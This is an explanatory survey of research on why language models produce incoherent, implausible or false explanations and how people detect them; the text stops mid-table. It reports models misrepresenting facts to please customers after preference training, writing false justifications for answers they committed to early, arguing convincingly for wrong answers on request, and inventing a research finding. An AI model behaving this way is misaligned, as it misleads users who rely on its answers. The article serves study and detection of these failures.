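# Incoherent and implausible explanations from language models: how they arise and how people detect them

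## What makes an explanation incoherent or implausible

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and they usually support their answers with detail such as figures, causes or the steps of a calculation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call this detail an explanation, in the everyday sense of reasons why an answer is right.

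A language model's explanation can be fluent and confidently worded but still incoherent or implausible. It is incoherent if its statements cannot all be true together, or if they do not support its conclusion. It is implausible if it conflicts with what most adults know about the world.

### How a language model writes

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred rounds. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a different answer on a second try.

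The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, called pre-training, developers give the model an enormous collection of documents and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next in each. Predicting well can require complex skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned some version of long multiplication. But a model that has only been pre-trained will continue a forum argument as readily as a proof.

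Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers run it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. This includes preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, also describes reinforcement for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the reward depends on whether the result is correct. Developers have also trained many recent models to work through a problem in an intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before giving the final answer.

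Writing one token at a time does not rule out planning. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that the concept "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and when they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead of "rabbit".

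An explanation of why an answer is right can be good even if the model reached the answer some other way. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the one. But Anthropic found that it used two parallel computations, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit.

### Fluency, coherence, plausibility and truth

Fluency is how smoothly a text reads. Coherence is how well its statements fit with one another and with its conclusion. Plausibility is how well they fit with common knowledge, and truth is how well they fit with the facts. A text can be fluent without being coherent, plausible or true.

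An explanation can also be fluent, coherent and plausible but still false. For their experiment on readers, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for wrong answers to factual questions. One wrong answer was that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. The explanation included densities of 1,000 to 2,000 hairs per square inch for humans and 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas, along with the point that dense fur keeps gorillas warm. The figures support the answer and nothing in the explanation conflicts with common sense, but the two species have about the same density of hair. Gorillas look hairier because their hair is coarser.

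Surprise is a poor sign that a claim is wrong. For example, more people have reached the deepest point of the Mariana Trench than have walked on the moon, but fewer than half of the people in a pilot test by Kim and colleagues knew this.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses "plausible" in another sense, to describe explanations that strike people as convincing and logical. It contrasts these with "faithful" explanations, which accurately represent the model's own reasoning. An explanation that conflicts with common knowledge can be plausible in this sense if the reader is too hurried to notice the conflict.

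### Faults in the text itself

The easiest check for a reader is to look for contradictions within the text. One question in the same experiment was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong answer was yes, with the explanation that Brazil is the continent's largest and most populous country. It then gave Brazil's population as over 213 million and South America's as around 430 million, and called the first figure a significant majority of the second, although it is about half.

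By the explanation's own figures, Brazil's 213 million people make up 49.5% of the continent's 430 million. Two thirds would be about 287 million, or about 74 million more. A reader can find this error without looking anything up. Even if the population figures were wrong, the explanation would still fail, because its figures contradict its claim.

ChatGPT made this mistake after the researchers asked it why "yes" was correct, though they report getting similar answers when they simply asked the question. Of their 12 explanations for wrong answers, two others contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs, and tried to explain away the discrepancy by mentioning air-filled spaces. In the other, it wrote that every mammal except the platypus bears live young, but two sentences later listed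 echidnas among the egg-layers. Readers can spot these two contradictions just by paying attention, but spotting the error about Brazil requires a division that many people would not stop to do.

If two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, and a reader can see that without outside knowledge. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, apply this logic to pairs of statements by the same model. The reader cannot tell from the contradiction alone which statement is false, or assume that the other is true. Among the self-contradictions they collected from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, both statements were false in 63.1% of cases.

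Mündler and colleagues looked for contradictions by having a model write a second sentence on the same point as one it had already written. In one pair, the model described the PlayStation 4 as the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one sentence and as the fourth in the other. Because this kind of contradiction is between two answers, someone who asks only once will not see it, however carefully they read.

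### Faults that common knowledge exposes

Readers need some outside knowledge to spot other faults, but nothing that takes study. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) built an error scheme named Scarecrow around what ordinary readers can spot. They paid online workers to learn the scheme and then mark up short passages of news prose, some by journalists and some by models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. For each problem, the workers highlighted the words, chose one of ten labels, rated the severity and wrote down what was wrong.

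The label "commonsense" covers violations of a basic understanding of the world. One example puts nearly 100,000 astronauts in a colony far over the South Pole, which readers can recognize as wrong without knowing how many people are currently in space. Another describes a dress that customers can have stitched at their favorite spa.

Scarecrow uses the label "Incoherent" for sentences its other categories don't cover, which are grammatical, on topic, and free of repetition and contradiction, but still baffling. In one, a husband draws a map of cheese toast on his wife's toast, and she then serves the dish to their children for the first time. In another, cats show fear by breaking apart parts of the brain to keep the others from escaping. A false claim can have a clear meaning, but it is hard to say what would have to happen for the sentence about cats to be true.

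Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also provide examples. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek to someone who wants a car washed 50 meters from home and asks whether to drive or walk. Both recommended walking and gave numbered reasons, though one allowed that mobility problems might justify driving. Neither accounted for the fact that the car has to be there, which makes the inefficiency of driving 50 meters irrelevant. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models on similar brainteasers, attributes the failure to models not applying knowledge they have, since a model can state elsewhere that a car must be present for a wash.

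The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle that a model answered wrongly and defended with an implausible explanation. The riddle describes something dark as night that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube". It conceded that sugar is white, claimed that a cube looks dark once it is in coffee, and concluded that the answer fitted nicely. Anyone who has seen a sugar cube can reject this without solving the riddle. The text leading up to a correct answer can also fail to make sense. A reasoning model correctly answered that it was a coffee bean, but one line of its trace has a candle being "ground down as it burns", and another gives a reason against the candle and the pencil as though it were a reason for them.

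### Faults that need an outside reference

Some errors have no visible signs in the text and don't contradict common knowledge. To catch them, a reader needs a source, an expert, or their own specialist knowledge.

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes such a case. In April 2026 Illingworth, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Claude to summarize a paper Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops on environmental change with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol. The study did not examine memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in the paper. The summary also got the year wrong.

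Illingworth caught the error "only because the paper is mine" and remarks that a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked. This is one anecdote about a summary, from someone who has had better experiences with newer models. The claim that poetry had a 27% effect on memory is consistent with the rest of the summary, and some other study could have found it. A reader would have to compare the summary with the paper to see that this one did not. An explanation based on an invented finding is equally hard to catch, even if it reasons carefully from that finding.

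A nonsense question sounds technical but rests on a premise that makes no sense, so it has no correct explanation. One of Scarecrow's examples describes "phytoromatic acid" as a common element in the periodic table. Asking where in the table it belongs would be a nonsense question. Readers who remember that acids are not elements would immediately recognize that a fluent answer was wrong, but others would have to look it up.

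### Which faults show on the page

Scarecrow sorts its ten labels into language errors, factual errors and "reader issues", the last being passages that a reader cannot verify without help. Bad grammar, repetition and straying from the topic matter little here. The other seven make a rough map of what a reader can hope to notice:

| Scarecrow label | Example | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
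| Self-contradiction | A mall will furlough hundreds of workers but has no plans to restrict working hours | The text alone |
| Bad math | Half of ten apples is four | The text and simple arithmetic |
| Incoherent | A map of cheese toast, drawn on toast | The text, with some common knowledge |
| Commonsense | A dress stitched at a spa | Common knowledge |
| Encyclopedic | Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau | General knowledge, if the reader has it |
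| Technical jargon | A "photovoltaic" plant | Specialist knowledge |
| Needs Google | A solar plant built for a record low $129 per megawatt-hour | An outside reference |

The last two labels mark only possible problems. Dou and colleagues told their workers not to look up anything they labeled "needs Google", so the label means only that a statement needs checking. Workers applied these labels more often to journalists' prose than to any model's. "Needs Google" would have applied to both Illingworth's 27% and the paper's real findings.

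The boundaries between categories also depend on the reader. A reader who knows who governs Japan will classify the Trudeau sentence as a known error, but others will want to look it up. The Brazil answer fits both of the first two rows. Scarecrow has no separate category for true statements that fail to support a conclusion, which is the flaw in the argument for walking to the car wash. Dou and colleagues designed the scheme for news paragraphs, where writers have less to argue.

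The useful measure of whether people notice such faults is wrong-answer acceptance, the share of a model's wrong answers that readers accept as right. If readers see 40 wrong answers and accept 30, it is 75%. Researchers also call it misjudgment, the false positive rate or overreliance. It needs to be read alongside the share of right answers that readers accept, because a reader who rejected every answer would score 0% but learn nothing from the chatbot.

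Researchers disagree about where bad explanations come from. Some attribute them to text prediction itself, because a model must always supply a next word, whether or not a good reason is available. Anthropic observes that this kind of training rewards making things up. Others blame later training, which rewards what people like to read, and hope that better training will remove the fault. Agarwal and colleagues similarly worry that demand for user-friendly explanations makes them more convincing but less faithful.

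A separate dispute is whether readers can tell a bad explanation from a good one by the text alone. A reader could refute the Brazil answer using the figures it contained, but the summary of Illingworth's paper contained nothing a reader could use to refute it.

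## The view that text prediction itself produces bad explanations

A language model writes one token at a time, and no separate step checks each sentence against the facts or the sentences before it. People who blame text prediction for bad explanations see this as the root cause. In their view, the same process produces both sound and incoherent explanations, and it has worked as intended if the text reads like something a person would write.

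### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a philosophical case for this view in 2024, describing ChatGPT's output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter pays no attention to the truth and may happen to say true things, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. By Frankfurt's definition, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in its post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, bullshitters do misrepresent what they are up to.

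Hicks, Humphries and Slater drop that last condition for what they call soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces it whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its being designed to produce convincing text, and any accuracy is a by-product. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a false answer is a lapse in a process that normally tracks the facts.

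*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further, arguing that language models reproduce formal relationships between words and have no knowledge, so strictly speaking they can't make truthful claims, lie or even make mistakes.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents, and that ChatGPT is not one. The definition of soft bullshit avoids most of this objection, but indifference to truth can't by itself explain why a model gives a bad explanation. A pocket calculator does not intend to tell the truth either, and its answers are nearly always right. The argument also needs an account of how the model writes.

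In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described an early demonstration, in which he and David Bender put nonsense questions to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. *Comment on Techno feudalism, here we come*, by the forum user steeznson, reproduces two of the questions. GPT-3 gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered as if the trip had taken place.

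*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* replied that the prompt was partly to blame. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so an answer usually follows a question. GPT-3 could reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions if the prompt warned it that some would appear and offered that reply. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tried this with mixed results. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license and whether Homer quoted the Sermon on the Mount in the *Iliad*.

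### An explanation is one more output

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) applies a related argument to explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. A true account of how it produced the output would have to draw on its parameters, its training data or its internal activity at the time. Sarkar argues that the model can't access this information, so its explanation can't report it. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't give the model any more access to its own workings.

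Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. People risk mistaking it for an independent check. Lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and named two legal databases that supposedly contained them.

Models can still give good explanations, although if this argument is right, a good explanation is not evidence that the model reasoned well. Claude's account of carrying the one was a sound reason for its sum, even though it had added the numbers by another method. Sarkar points out that people rarely mention their neurons when they explain themselves, and that what a spreadsheet formula does matters more to its user than how the model produced it. Sarkar would keep exoplanations as an aid to critical thinking,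 with a disclaimer and arguments on both sides.

A test of newer models gives Sarkar's view some support. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. With each action, the models rated their own strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as resetting their internal state but had no effect on the task. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool had a smaller effect, so the ratings depended on the wording of the tool's description. The models were reporting on their own state, and such reports may behave differently from reasons for an answer. Szeider also leaves open whether the wording changed some internal state that the ratings then described correctly.

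*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared explanations with results in two technical tasks, compiler optimization and hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that control how another model trains). In the task where the model could observe little of what caused the results, the success rate of its actions was 31 percentage points higher than its rate of correct explanations. In the other task, the success rate was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell which were correct. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 61-point difference between the tasks has a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91.

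### The answer comes first

Chatbots often give the answer first and the reasons second. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows how this order can produce a bad explanation. When GPT-4 was asked whether 10,733 is a prime number, it began its reply with "No", although the number is prime. That word then became part of the text the model had to continue. In ordinary writing, "No" is followed by a reason, so GPT-4 said that the number could be factored. The natural continuation of that claim was a pair of factors, and GPT-4 gave 3 × 3,577, which equals 10,731.

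The researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable next token given the preceding text, but the result was still false. The explanation was post hoc because the model had already given its answer and the rest of the text had to support it.

The first word of an answer can be wrong because a model makes one pass through its layers for each token, which allows only a fixed amount of computation. Testing whether a large number is prime, or tracing a route through a network, takes many steps that depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results implying that one pass is not enough for large problems of this kind, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. A model that starts its answer to such a problem with "Yes" or "No" has therefore often not computed the answer.

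"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT on three sets of 500 questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer.

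The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation, for example whether 10,733 is divisible by 3. ChatGPT recognized 67.37% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87.03%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when an early mistake leads the model to make further claims that it would reject if asked about them separately.

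The figures for prime numbers need careful interpretation because every number in that set was prime. A model that always answered "no" would get every question wrong and every follow-up question right, since the factors it had proposed could not be real. That would look like snowballing even if the model could not check factors. The senator and flight questions avoid this problem because the wrong answer was "yes" and the right reply to the follow-up was "no".

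If committing to an answer too early causes these errors, reasoning first should help, and it did. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But errors in the reasoning could still snowball. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when only two did, then based its route on the third. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

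This mechanism matters most for models that reply without a reasoning trace, like the one that defended "sugar cube" as the answer to a riddle. But a trace can also end in a wrong conclusion, and any explanation the model writes afterward then has to justify that conclusion, just as GPT-4 gave false factors to justify a wrong answer.

Users can put the wrong answer there themselves. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, picked the second-best answer to each and asked models to argue for it. The models included the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after they saw the explanation:

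| Model that wrote the explanation | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large enough to matter much. The "before" ratings differ by up to 0.78 points even though raters were judging the same wrong answers, so differences between raters were bigger than any effect of the explanations.

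In another test, the models had to label the relation between two sentences. The first described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but the researchers told GPT-4 to argue for "neutral", meaning that it neither follows nor conflicts. GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. If the second sentence is accurate, it follows from the first, so the explanation supports the answer that GPT-4 was arguing against. Ajwani and colleagues call this reframing the question. They used a newer version of GPT-4 to label the explanations, and it identified reframing in more than 90% of those for sentence pairs.

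They also gave models an abstract version of the task, in which the models had to find another route through a simple graph to a specified point. Most of the models failed, which suggests that their arguments for wrong answers did not come from careful logical search. The main experiment is limited because its prompts told the models to convince the audience that the wrong answer was definitely correct. A human debater given the same instruction would also have argued for that answer. The experiment shows that a model can argue for whatever answer it receives, but not how often it would do so without being told to.

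### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Snowballing starts with a mistake, but other bad explanations start with a correct statement that the model then fails to apply. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When they asked, it agreed that the words did not rhyme.

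*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that exams work for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. In the paper's notation, a correct interpretation *f\** labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. But a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. It could then agree with *f\** on the whole keystone and still differ on other examples. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and calls each example where the model differs a "potemkin".

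To see how often this happens, they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example that met certain constraints and at editing one. They were better at judging whether something was an example, getting about 27% wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The evidence that people who understand a concept would not make these mistakes is qualitative.

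A model that fails in this way might have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or it might have conflicting ideas. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether it was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the two disagree, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance. The average was 0.22, or disagreement in 11% of cases. Halving the scores makes them easier to compare with the error rates:

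| Model | Incoherence score | Disagreed with its own earlier output | Produced a wrong example after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | about 30% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | about 10% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | about 7% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | about 7% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | about 5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 39% |

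Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. The table supports this well for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less well for the others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost never contradicted itself but still got 39% of its examples wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, had an incoherence score of 0.03, though it was not part of the test with definitions. Consistent mistakes may be worse for users, because GPT-4o will sometimes reject its own bad example when asked to check it, but a model like R1 will probably confirm it.

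A second automated test found more disagreement. Models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both those answers and versions they had deliberately made slightly wrong. Their grades were wrong in about 31% of cases. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

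Text prediction could explain why a model defines a concept correctly but gives a wrong example of it. Definitions of a haiku or a Nash equilibrium appear many times in training text, while a new example has to satisfy the definition in words that perhaps nobody has written before. The study measured how often models made this mistake, but it did not test whether text prediction causes it.

### Do errors compound?

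Another argument is that even a model that is nearly perfect at each step will usually make a mistake somewhere in a long explanation. If each step has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that every step is sound is about 67% for 20 steps, 36% for 50 steps and 13% for 100 steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that, across many 20-step explanations, an average of 98% of steps are correct. If 2% of the explanations are wrong at every step, the other 98% have no errors. If no explanation has more than one error, then 40% contain an error (20 × 2%) and 60% have none. So the same average is compatible with anything from 60% to 98% of explanations having no errors. Snowballing makes errors cluster, since one false claim leads to more. For a given average, clustering raises the share of explanations with no errors but makes the remaining ones worse.

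The argument also assumes that the model never corrects a bad step. If a model catches and repairs half of its unsound steps before it finishes, the effective share of sound steps rises from 98% to 99%, and the chance that all 20 are sound rises to 82%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 96%. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 acknowledged and revised an early mistake in only a limited number of cases. A reasoning trace gives a model more opportunity to correct mistakes before it commits to a final answer.

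Even if no errors were repaired, 67% would be the chance of a flawless explanation, which differs from the chance of a correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the final answer was sometimes right even though the steps before it were invalid.

### Do models register that a question is impossible?

Researchers can test the claim that language models have no knowledge of the world by recording the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study that compared these numbers for commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences in several open models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. It reports that the models do understand the real world on a basic level.

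*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, August 2026) examines why models answer questions that have no answer. It uses pairs of mathematics and programming problems, one answerable and the other breaking a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model gave it as 0. In Python, checking whether the number 1 starts with the character "1" causes an error because that operation works only on text, but a model answered "True".

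They tested 11 models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each, they looked for a single direction in the internal activity that separated the answerable problems from the impossible ones before the model wrote anything. The average AUC was 0.939, which means the measure would correctly rank a random pair of problems, one of each kind, about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

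To find out why the models answer anyway, Du and Hu compared this direction with the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. The average cosine between them was 0.087, where 1 would mean that the directions were the same and 0 that they were at right angles. The models almost never responded to an impossible problem with a standard refusal. Du and Hu conclude that the information is present but does not reach the mechanism that produces refusals, which they call a routing failure.

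To test whether the direction affects what a model writes, they also pushed the model's internal activity along it during the reply. In Mistral-7B, stronger pushes increased the share of answerable programming problems that the model treated as invalid, up to 35.4%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect.

The study's main conclusions cover only problems that break formal rules. Du and Hu put questions with false premises, such as the one about the Golden Gate Bridge in Egypt, in a separate category. They used language models to help label the replies in the steering experiment, and no person reviewed every label. The model also may not normally use a signal that researchers can measure, and Du and Hu caution against reading more into the phrase "the model knows". *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct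 between whether the model represents a question as answerable and whether it declines to answer.

For ordinary factual questions, a model's hidden states may not contain a better answer than the one it gives. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labeled questions to find a direction in the hidden states that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters on three knowledge benchmarks. In all 36 combinations, the direction picked out fewer correct answers than the best method based on the model's own output, by 3.4 to 26 points. But on a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the direction did better in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points.

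These findings count against the claim in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that language models have no knowledge at all. They are weaker evidence against the charge that the models are indifferent to truth. Frankfurt's bullshitters may know the truth and ignore it, and a model that detects an impossible problem and answers it anyway fits that description fairly well. Du and Hu also found that the separation between the two directions largely existed before the models were trained as assistants, which fits the view that text prediction is the cause. But the steering experiment shows that a strong enough signal can change a model's reply, so the failure to act on it need not be permanent.

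## The view that training rewards produce them and better training removes them

If a model can detect that a problem is impossible and still answers it, its training may have taught it to answer. The rival view is that models learn to give bad explanations, and that a different reward could stop them from doing so. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

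### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They concede that pre-training produces errors even if every training document is true. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that has only been pre-trained will make false statements at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. The proof does not assume that the model writes one word at a time.

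Later training could remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements, yet it would rank above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

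Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an admission of ignorance might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so a habit of guessing can spread even if nobody wants it.

A later version of the argument, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows what each would score per 100 questions if a wrong answer cost one point:

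| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When the prompt included an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, and GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%. The two models had about the same knowledge, but GPT-5-mini guessed less often until it was instructed to.

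### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 50% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
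|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that answers when it is 50% sure gains 1 point half the time and loses 3 the other half, for an average of −1, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure should still answer.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, since a model cannot adjust for a penalty it has not been given. In their 2026 experiment, telling GPT-5 the rule, under which a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, raised its average score under that rule from 0.05 to 0.18. Having it answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed raised the score to 0.30. When no rule was stated and answers were scored on accuracy alone, the same method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer aiming for accuracy might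 leave it out.

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the precaution, even though they were told the rule. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Some developers have begun to count errors against their models. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

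This scoring applies to answers and affects explanations only indirectly. A model that declines to say whether 10,733 is prime has no answer to support with invented factors. But a right answer with an incoherent explanation still gets full marks. Kalai and colleagues leave nonsensical text out of their analysis because they think the best models rarely produce it.

### What people reward when they rate answers

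Preference training adds a second incentive, to earn high ratings. Raters judge how good a reply looks and may have no way to check it. If a confident explanation looks more competent than a hedged one, confidence earns reward whether or not the reasons are sound. Longer replies can also earn reward by looking thorough, and agreeable ones by pleasing the rater. Automated graders have a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

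Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what happens when training rewards immediate satisfaction. In their simulated shop, an assistant could see some or all of a product's features, but the customer could see only the price. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked it, or left this unknown. They then compared small Llama models before and after preference training. For Llama 3 8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

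| What the assistant's information showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Over the same training, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

To find out whether the models had become confused or just careless with the truth, Liang and colleagues measured the models' beliefs separately from their claims. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the point and took the probability of its first token as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when the two are almost unrelated. Because the formula ignores the sign of *r*, a consistent liar also scores near 0, which fits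 Frankfurt's point that liars have to keep track of the truth.

Preference training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models still represented the truth about as well as before but had become less committed to reporting it. However, the index also tends to rise when a model makes the same claim nearly every time, because little variation is left to correlate with belief, and this repetition was much of the problem here.

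They also counted four kinds of empty or misleading speech, in the shop and in two other sets of prompts. One of these, BullshitEval, covers 100 assistant roles, and the other covers political topics. All four became more common after preference training:

| Category | Meaning | Shop | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Appealing language without substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
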